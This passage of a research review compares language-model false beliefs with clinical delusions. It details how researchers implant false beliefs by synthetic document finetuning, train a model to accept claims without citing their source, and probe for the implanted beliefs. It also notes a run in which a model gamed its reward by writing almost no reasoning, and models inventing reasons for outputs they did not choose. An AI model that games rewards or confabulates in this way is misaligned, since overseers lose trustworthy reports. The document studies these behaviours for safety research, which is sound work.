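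Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) are more sceptical. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they deny that a chatbot literally believes anything. They see it as continuing a script in which one character is a helpful assistant. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. In their view, it is playing a well-informed person from 2018, and only the character has the belief. If they are right, a model that seems deluded can only be playing a deluded character.

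This changes less in practice than one might expect. Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish errors stored in the weights, which stay nearly the same each time someone regenerates the answer, from inventions, which vary. They also accept that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a role. Their paper is about base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chatbot, and they say the effect of that training is unclear.

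Others argue that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means a model uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce.

Some direct evidence also suggests that playing a part differs from holding a view. Sturgeon (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play changed what models said but had little effect on how they represented the claims internally. In models with emergent misalignment, a broad turn to bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, the representation moved further towards "true", though not all the way. These models defended their false claims about half the time when challenged, compared with about a sixth for role-play. This difference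 would be surprising if everything a model said were role-play to the same degree.

"Deluded" means something different on each view. On the functional view, it describes a pattern of answers and actions. Herrmann and Levinstein would also require the model to represent the falsehood internally as true, and Shanahan and colleagues would apply the word only to the character the model plays. The functional sense is enough to build the analogy, but a claim that also meets the internal standards is a much better candidate for a delusion.

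### Candidates for the two factors

For a model, the first factor could be a set of false training documents, such as the invented ones about baking cakes, a false premise in the user's question, or a wrong result from a search tool. It could also be a disturbance that researchers introduce directly into the model's internal activity, or a mistake early in the model's answer that the model processes again at every later step.

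Some of these candidates fit better than others. A model's own mistake resembles the recurring wrong signal in Capgras because it stays in the context. Disturbed internal activity is the closest match, since it comes from inside the system. A wrong search result is more like a convincing lie, which anyone might believe. Training documents are the hardest to classify because training on them changes the weights, which also hold the knowledge the model would use to check the claim. Training may therefore both suggest the idea and weaken the model's ability to reject it.

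There are three main candidates for the second factor. A model may check a claim poorly against what it has stored, as when the cake model wrote down the correct temperature and still chose the wrong one. It may defer to the user. Or it may favor conclusions that let it finish a task, such as dismissing a failed test as a glitch because the alternative is to start again.

Deference alone is a poor second factor, because nothing makes a sycophantic model keep an idea that the user has dropped. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged models over settled facts in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. They concluded that the models did not treat these facts as core beliefs, which normally resist debunking. A model that abandons a true claim under pressure will probably abandon a false one too, unless the pressure always pushes in the same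 direction. Poor checking and task-driven reasoning better explain why a belief would last.

It is also unclear what would make any of these faults abnormal. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett distinguish statistical abnormality (being unusual) from functional abnormality (failing to work as it should). If most chatbots defer to users, deference is statistically normal for them, and a model that adopts a false idea by deferring is closer to Maher's patient, who reasons much like everyone else. The two-factor account needs a standard for how a model's checking should work.

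What gives the hypothesis content is a prediction that each factor can occur without the other:

| | Checking works | Checking is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **No false input** | Ordinary beliefs | Ordinary beliefs on this subject, but little resistance to a false idea if one comes along |
| **False input** | The model considers the idea and drops it | An entrenched false belief |

Maher's one-factor theory would fit language models better than the two-factor account if a strong enough input entrenched a false belief even in a model whose checking worked. A single-process theory such as prediction error would fit better if every disturbance that introduced a false idea also damaged the checking.

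Gershman notes that Bayes' rule does not explain where a patient's abnormal data come from. With a language model, the experimenter creates the input and chooses its strength, which is a large advantage over studying patients.

### Injecting a concept

Activation steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used it to test whether models notice such a disturbance. To get a pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

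At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

The models failed in different ways depending on the strength of the injection. At low strengths, they usually did not detect the injected concept. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. After an injection of "vegetables", a model said that fruits and vegetables "are good for me".

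A strong enough disturbance overwhelmed the model, which seems to support Maher. But the model's answers were then confused or garbled, and did not express a coherent belief that it could defend.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a delusion. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for that word while the model was reading the sentence, the model tended to say it had meant the word and make up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect. In one transcript Opus 4.1 defended its made-up reason with confidence, and in another it called the reason bizarre and backed away from it.

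The model's false claim is about its own past, and it arose much as Maher would expect. The volunteers in Nielsen's hand experiment also invented causes for what they saw. The model had an internal sign that it had been about to say "bread", so claiming the word as its own was a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. The experiment on the model measured only whether it disowned the word. To find a second factor, one would have to tell the model about the injection and see whether it still claimed the word.

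*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that a model's ability to notice an injection depends on its training. Before chat training, the open model Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often on trials with one, so its answers did not distinguish the two. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

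The same study traced how detection works in Gemma. Some internal features push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each only weakly informative, which together suppress the "no" features and allow a "yes". When the researchers returned the "no" features to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms later in the network. A model can therefore detect an injection without identifying the concept, which recalls the dispute over whether Capgras patients sense a vague oddity or see a stranger.

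One objection is that injections just make models more likely to say yes. Godet found this effect in Mistral 22B, even on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. But Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions, and the Gemma study found that no single "yes" direction could explain detection. The ability to detect injections therefore seems real but unreliable.

It also fits part of the prediction, because the response to a disturbance can change while the disturbance stays the same. But the second factor concerns rejecting a false statement about the world, which is different from reporting an odd internal state.

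### Recovering from steering

Models sometimes correct themselves without anyone asking about injections. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests to explain how to do something, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off to say it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well.

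McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of the restarts were improvements, so it recovered in 3.8% of answers. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, each recovered in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track after any drift raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

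The steering stays on throughout. In that respect, the recovered model resembles Tranel's patients with frontal damage, who have the abnormal input but no delusion. The details support the analogy less well.

To test what triggers a restart, the researchers copied the off-topic openings into the same model with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. Reading the off-topic text was evidently enough to trigger a restart, without a separate internal signal that something was wrong. Restarts succeeded about 95% of the time without steering but only about half the time with it, so the steering that caused the error also interfered with correcting it. The two-factor account holds that abnormal input leaves evaluation intact, so a single-process theory explains this result more easily.

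Under steering, the model stayed on topic better after it corrected itself and restarted. Fresh text scored 8.7 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an on-topic passage and 54.5 for text that followed the model's own correction, so recent on-topic words explain only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Switching them off cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce it. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but no more successfully.

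The models' recovery only weakly resembles an intact second factor. People with sound belief evaluation reject the impostor idea almost every time, whereas the best of these models recovered about once in 26 answers. That may understate what models can do, because the count left out silent corrections and none of the five was a recent frontier model. The larger problem is that the models were correcting a change of subject, not a false belief. A proper test would steer a model towards accepting a specific falsehood, offer it contrary evidence, and separately vary the quality of its checking.

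### Where the analogy is weakest

In Capgras, the first factor is a missing bodily response, and a language model has no body. This may not stop the account from carrying over, because Coltheart and colleagues think the abnormal data reach the patient's reasoning unconsciously. On their version, a misleading signal matters whether or not anyone feels it. *Emergence of psychopathological computations* likewise proposes extending psychiatric theories to AI without assuming experience or a body.

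This reply won't satisfy everyone, because the analogy depends on treating delusions as beliefs. That remains the dominant approach, but *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a rival view, in which a psychotic delusion is a change in the basic structure of experience and the belief emerges from that change. If the rival view is right, a system without experience could have the false belief but lack what makes it a delusion.

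Memory is another difference. A patient's delusion persists from one day to the next, but a model starting a new conversation keeps only the false beliefs in its weights or in a saved memory file. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity that is tied to a conversation's memory and has "quasi-beliefs". On that view, a false belief that lasts for the whole conversation would last as long as the entity that holds it.

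Smolin and Wilder's results give this some support. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning the model had just written. So instances of one model can hold somewhat different beliefs even when they start from the same facts.

Finally, unlike a patient, who is one person, a model can produce many characters. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, training shapes the psychology of one of them, the Assistant. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* describes a dispute over whether the Assistant differs from a role such as John F. Kennedy. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that the best candidate for a mind could be a single running conversation, a persona within that conversation, or a persona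 that belongs to the model as a whole. The same error repeated in a thousand conversations might therefore be a single lasting delusion or a separate, brief delusion in each conversation.

This question can remain unsettled for practical purposes, because researchers can check whether a false belief survives a change of persona. They would also have to recheck the second factor after the change. In the Gemma study, the model falsely reported injected thoughts when it answered as a character named Bob, but not when it answered as the Assistant.

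## Can training give a model a false belief that survives scrutiny?

Training can give a model a false belief that survives a good deal of scrutiny, as long as the claim isn't too implausible. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on a false claim and then try to argue the model out of it. These experiments also bear on the two-factor account, because researchers control the false input and can separately test how well the model checks it.

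The main method for giving a model a false belief is synthetic document finetuning, which further trains the model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use it to build models with known false beliefs, then try out tests and monitoring tools on them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes using the method often in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*.

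### A world in which the claim is true

Slocum and colleagues begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. In the world where cakes are baked at 450°F, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter. Another false claim is that traders unconsciously favor prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The invented world for that claim includes a named discoverer, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund that used the discovery to improve its predictions. These invented details answer questions that the claim alone would raise, and they give the model material it can use to defend the claim.

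A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generate 40,000 documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens (words and parts of words), and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then train a chat model to predict the text of the mixture, much as developers initially train a model. Without the web pages, the trained model is more likely to bring up its new belief in unrelated conversations.

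They tested 24 claims in four classes, according to how strongly each claim conflicts with what a model already knows:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data end | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Particular news reports |
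| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The baking claim is in the egregious class, along with claims that honeybees can break the sound barrier and that the Berlin Wall was a hoax.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one claim at a time. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried prompting, in which the claim appears only in the instructions at the start of the context. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and kept the most effective one. They also tried to find the layer where the model stores a fact and edit the weights there directly, so that the model associates "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

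### Using and defending the claim

The first measure of belief depth is whether a model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. Slocum and colleagues asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology. It recommended them and cited the invented research. When they asked it to estimate how much tuition such programmes bring in, it listed the invented discovery among the reasons for demand. A second model graded each answer by whether it was consistent with the claim being true or false, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

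Both finetuning and prompting led models to use most of the false claims in this way, except for the egregious ones. Direct editing mostly failed. It often changed one detail of the claim and left the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, so the edited model had no coherent story to reason from.

The variety of the documents mattered a lot. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions just as well but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Direct questions are therefore not enough to test a belief, because a model can reliably repeat a claim without having connected it to anything else.

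The second measure is whether the claim survives a challenge. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One set of training documents said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told a model trained on these documents that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It still said the amendment had passed. A model given the false claim only in its instructions gave the correct result under the same challenge.

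In the hardest of the main challenges, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions in the false claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had been given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Finetuning usually prevented this, and many finetuned models tried to convince Claude of the claim by citing details from the invented world.

How hard a debate is depends on the opponent's arguments, though. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude objected that such a narrow win could hardly have had legal effects so quickly. The finetuned model answered each objection, for example by citing high turnout in rural counties. But Claude never said that the voters had rejected the amendment, so the model needed to keep its story consistent more than it needed to resist evidence.

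Actual evidence worked much better than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true world, the finetuned models abandoned many of their false claims. But they may not have weighed the evidence well, since search results that supported a false claim had a similar effect on the original model, which had started with the correct belief. Models seem to defer to an authoritative document in their context whether or not it is accurate, so these implanted beliefs are harder to change with argument than with documents.

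Slocum and colleagues tested whether the finetuned models were only playing along with their training by building scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. An ordinary model told to pretend the claim was true often dropped the pretence. The finetuned models stuck to subtle false claims, and to false news dated before their training data ended, much more often than that model did.

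### Does thinking longer help?

A model that reasons before it answers might notice its mistake. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways. They asked for more steps, asked for deeper analysis, told it to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. They also told it to question whether its own knowledge was reliable.

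None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims. Once the model had taken a side in its chain of thought, it switched in at most 10% of cases for every claim. When it did switch, it usually went from the false belief to the true one on egregious claims, but the other way on more plausible ones.

Longer reasoning adds no new evidence, so it helps only if the model recalls something that conflicts with the false claim and gives it enough weight. The cake model recalled the usual temperature but gave it too little weight. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they firmly believe, though they say future training might change this.

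Their experiment also stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or under a thousand words, because Qwen repeated itself beyond that point. That is short for a reasoning model today, and one that can think productively for much longer might do better. Greater size alone didn't help. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the larger ones believed the false claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the experiments, was one of the easiest to convince.

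### Where implantation fails

Beliefs in the egregious claims were much more fragile. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model could evidently still check the claim, but did so only when asked. Many patients with delusions likewise admit that their belief sounds preposterous. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and asked which was more likely, neither finetuned nor prompted models showed much belief in the egregious claims.

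How plausible a model found a claim before training was a good predictor of how deeply training would implant it. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in depth among the 24 claims. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted depth less well.

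We would expect something similar from Bayes' rule. The documents are evidence for the claim, and the less probable the claim was to begin with, the more evidence the model should need to believe it. The egregious claims did need more documents than the others, for which between 2,000 and 10,000 were usually enough.

In another respect, the models did not reason like careful Bayesians at all. Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document at the top as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A document with that label is no evidence for its claim, yet the label weakened only the egregious beliefs and made little or no difference to the rest, even when the researchers also listed the document's false statements. When they asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false.

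So the model could evaluate the documents, but training on them changed its beliefs anyway. Training adjusts the weights to make the text easier to predict. It doesn't require the model to judge whether the text is true, whereas a person who believes a rumour has at least had the chance to doubt it. On this evidence, the first factor can give a model a false belief without the second factor failing in the usual sense, because the model never evaluated the text during training.

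Slocum and colleagues found one way to block the belief entirely. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and the conversations began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

### What a truth probe can show

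The third measure of belief depth is whether the model represents the claim internally as it represents things it knows. Slocum and colleagues checked this with truth probes. When a model processes a statement, its activity at any one layer is a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

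Slocum and colleagues fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to 200 statements with known answers, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. If the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is zero, the probe gives a probability of 50%, and if it is 3, the probability is about 95%. They then applied the probe to statements about the implanted claim and counted a success only when it classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

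By this test, finetuning and prompting both succeeded on most claims outside the egregious class. But the prompted models often dropped their claims under pressure, so a reading of "true" doesn't establish a firm belief. The probe may partly measure what the model is going along with at the moment. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the readings fell further for the prompted models than for the finetuned ones.

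In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and trained new probes specifically to tell them apart. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, to make sure it hadn't just memorised its examples. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So for the most plausible claims, no simple difference of this kind separated implanted falsehoods from ordinary knowledge.

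The claims that the probes did flag are harder to interpret, because a probe can separate two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, the generated documents often described the claim as surprising, and the probe seems to have responded to that. Outsiders can use the same quirk to find implanted beliefs.

All of these results concern isolated facts, each with a small supporting story. A model can believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F without changing nearly everything else it knows, but a model that thought the Berlin Wall was a hoax would have to revise much of its knowledge of the Cold War. Finetuning did worst on egregious claims like that one. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about values, so their work provides little evidence about whether a model could come to hold a whole mistaken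 worldview.

### Training a model to believe what it is told

The method needs a new round of training for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any false statement placed between two markers in its instructions. They generated documents about thousands of false claims, put each claim between the markers at the start of the documents about it, and trained models on these documents. Then they tested the models on claims that had not appeared in training.

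In two-factor terms, the false idea comes from the instructions, and the training makes the model ready to accept it. The experiment therefore matches the second factor more closely than anything in the work on single claims does.

Their main measure, the belief rate, leaves out answers that cite the instructions. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 false claims and to 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond the first hundred added about 0.1. For false statements taken from two public collections rather than generated by the researchers, the rate was lower but rose in the same way, from about 0.16 to 0.6.

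The result was much weaker in Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model trained. It went along with about 90% of the claims, but most of the time it was following the instructions and said so. The rate at which it went along without citing the instructions never rose above 20%.

The beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those of models trained on a single claim. The user first says that reliable sources contradict the claim, then that authoritative references clearly state the opposite. After both rebuttals, the original model still held the false claim in fewer than 1% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. One trained model insisted both times that Netflix was founded in 1998 (the correct year is 1997). As in the Kansas debate, the user never gives the right answer or names a source, and a model that was correct should also hold firm.

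Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training to stop the model from citing its instructions. This stage rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning its source in the answer or chain of thought. This raised the belief rate, and the model now held 55% of its claims after push-back.

But they warn that the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so a model could earn it by not mentioning the instructions, without believing the claim any more than before. In one of their failed runs, for example, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

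### Looking for doubt inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger therefore wanted evidence that the reward hadn't shaped directly. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. A model's output stage ranks possible words using activity from the final layer, so the lens first converts activity from earlier layers into roughly the same form. It does this by multiplying each layer's activity by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final one. The output stage can then rank the words.

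If a model repeats something it takes to be false, words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" may rank highly even though it never writes them. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words were of this kind, in English or Chinese. These are the averages just after the model had read a claim in its instructions:

| Model | Claim in the instructions | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
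| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe marked claims | Unseen false claims | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe marked claims | True claims | 0.010 |

The model trained to believe marked claims showed no more sign of doubt about a false claim than about a true one. This is evidence that it wasn't privately rejecting what it said.

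It is weaker evidence that the model believed the claim. Training also reduced the number of falsity words for false statements that appeared without the markers, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the signal in general. Before the reward stage, the readings didn't predict which claims the model would defend against push-back. After it, the model tended to give up claims with higher readings more often, with a correlation of −0.37.

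Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on one false claim can make a model more credulous about other things. They asked models whether each of 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, was real or fictional. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real, while 25 models, each finetuned on a single false claim, averaged 34.3%. The finetuned models' confidence in real things hardly changed, and they still recognised most famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, as fictional. The model trained to believe marked claims averaged 11.6% on the invented things.

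This is the best evidence so far that false training documents can damage a model's ability to evaluate beliefs, as well as give it a false idea. It is limited to unfamiliar names in a small model. The documents are full of made-up people and institutions, so the model may simply have learned that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something real. But the result also fits impaired evaluation, since a Capgras patient with poor belief evaluation would do well on familiar questions and go wrong on a strange one.

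### Confident errors that nobody implanted

Ordinary training also leaves models confidently giving false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is partly because developers reward guessing. If a test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one in four chance of being right still scores a quarter of a mark on average. This explains why a model would sound sure of itself, but not why it would keep giving the same wrong answer, which a delusion requires.

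Xu and colleagues looked for these more stubborn errors. They count a wrong answer as a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. They used single measures of confidence and also an average of three: the probability the model gave to its own words, how often it repeated the answer when asked again, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was right. By this average, between 17% and 44% of the errors that five open models made on trivia questions were delusions.

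Larger models weren't much less prone to delusions, meaning mistakes made with confidence. Going from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion version cut errors from 40% to 25% of all answers, but cut delusions only from 9.0% to 8.4%.

The threshold for a delusion is lower than the word suggests, because it is the average confidence of correct answers, and many correct answers fall below that average. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in eight of every ten answers and 50% in the other two, regardless of whether they are right. Its average confidence is 86%, so 80% of its errors count as delusions. This is probably why asking models to state their confidence produced some of the highest delusion rates, including over 90% of errors for one small model.

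Still, the confident errors behaved differently from the others. When Xu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that it could answer "I don't know", it did so for 4% of the questions it had got confidently wrong and 19% of those it had got wrong with less confidence. With the most cautious instructions, the figures were 40% and 70%. The model also kept its confident errors more often than the others when it was asked to reconsider and to reply "I insist" only if it was completely sure the answer was accurate.

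Re-asking is a mild test, however, because it gives the model no reason to think it was wrong. When Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each question, delusions fell by 65% to 72% in the three models they tested, and other errors fell by 55% to 69%. If evidence corrects confident errors about as readily as less confident ones, most confident errors are better described as stable mistakes than as delusions in the psychiatric sense.

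Later studies confirm that confident errors are common, though none of them repeats the experiment exactly:

- *HACK* (2025) looked at errors on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three open models financial questions and counted an answer as confident if it came out the same in all eight further attempts. Between 5% and 19% of answers were confident and wrong on one set of questions, and between 4% and 7% on another. On the first set, the most accurate model also had the most confident errors.
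- *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They usually expressed less confidence in their wrong answers, but often not by enough to tell right from wrong reliably.

A model can also give a wrong answer after coming close to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined errors in which the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20%, and found that they made up a growing share of mistakes as models got larger. Many of these answers started correctly and went wrong partway through. A model that makes this kind of error has hardly settled on a false belief, even if it sounds certain.

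Ordinary training could nevertheless produce beliefs like the implanted ones. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities and mixed in wrong answers. Confident errors increased much more when the wrong answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that the consistency of their documents mattered far more than how realistic they looked, and that attributing the claim to well-known institutions made no difference. A misconception that many web pages repeat in the same form has the same advantage of consistency, though nobody planned it. Neither group has tested whether models hold such misconceptions as deeply as the implanted claims, but researchers could do so with the tests of belief depth.

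## How do a model's own words come to count as evidence for its mistakes?

A false belief can also build up within one conversation, without coming from false training documents. A model's context includes its own earlier sentences as well as the user's question, so it may treat a mistake in those sentences as information about the world.

A mistake can spread this way without being entrenched. An error merely carries over if it makes later errors more likely but the model would drop it if given good evidence. Most experiments on this subject show errors that carry over, although there is a theoretical reason to expect entrenchment too.

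### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a system that imitates experts can mislead itself. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Experts who know where the prize is always open the right box, and a model learns from records of their choices that leave out what they knew. The model does well when it only watches, because it can infer that the prize is in box 1 when an expert opens that box.

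The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and its choice becomes part of the record. In every record it was trained on, whoever opened a box knew that the prize was inside. The model therefore predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The same thing happens more gradually if the experts are fallible. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who names a box is right 90% of the time. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box that the expert names. If the expert names box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

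$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

If the model named box 1 itself, as a guess, this calculation still raises its belief from 0.5 to 0.9, although the guess provides no new evidence. After that first guess, the model assigns an 82% probability to an expert naming box 1. Because it writes what it predicts an expert would write, its second guess will probably also be box 1. Counting that guess as another expert's independent opinion raises the belief to about 0.99.

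The remedy is to treat the guess as an intervention, meaning an act that the model performed without the expert's knowledge. Such a guess is equally likely wherever the prize is. The 0.9 and the 0.1 in the formula therefore give way to two equal numbers, which cancel out:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = 0.5$$

The two methods also respond differently to evidence. Suppose that after both guesses, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the prize is in box 2:

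| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | Guesses count as expert opinions | Guesses count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one guess of box 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After a second guess of box 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After the witness names box 2 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A simulation by Ortega and colleagues shows how persistent such mistakes can be. A model imitated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong one in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times.

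The model kept choosing machine 3 despite losing because it counted each choice as evidence that the machine was good. Each choice multiplied by six the odds that machine 3 was better than any given rival (60% against 10%). A loss divided those odds by only three (25% against 75%), so even a losing round doubled them. In the three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

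Self-delusion requires a hidden cause that links the experts' actions to what the model observes later, as the location of the prize does here. If the model could see the prize, it would learn nothing more from its own choice. The distortion is also small if the rest of the context is informative enough. Ordinary text often meets the condition. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, but a model that writes the same sentence may have made it up.

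This argument is about systems trained only to imitate. Developers now also train models by rewarding good answers, which could teach the models to discount their own guesses. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Snowballing

In an early demonstration, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime, then explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685.

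When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered correctly that it wasn't. When shown them separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims it had made to support its answers, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. So the models produced most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, rather than because they lacked the information to reject them.

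The number alone determines whether it is prime, so strictly speaking there is no hidden cause here. But a person who starts an answer with "No" has normally done the division first. The model continues from its "No" as if it had done the division, though it hasn't.

These errors carried over, but the experiment doesn't show that they were entrenched, because nobody challenged the models within the same conversation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed most of the errors. The models then correctly answered every senator question, and at least 90% of the prime number questions and 70% of the flight questions. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in the reasoning could also lead to further false claims.

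*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer factual answers. Claims were more likely to be unsupported when they followed an unsupported claim than when they followed a supported one, and the ratio between the two rates rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this difference comes from topics the model knows nothing about. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.71. These lower ratios may still overstate the effect of one claim on the next, because a model's gaps in knowledge can cluster within a topic. The ratio can also rise with model size simply because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim.

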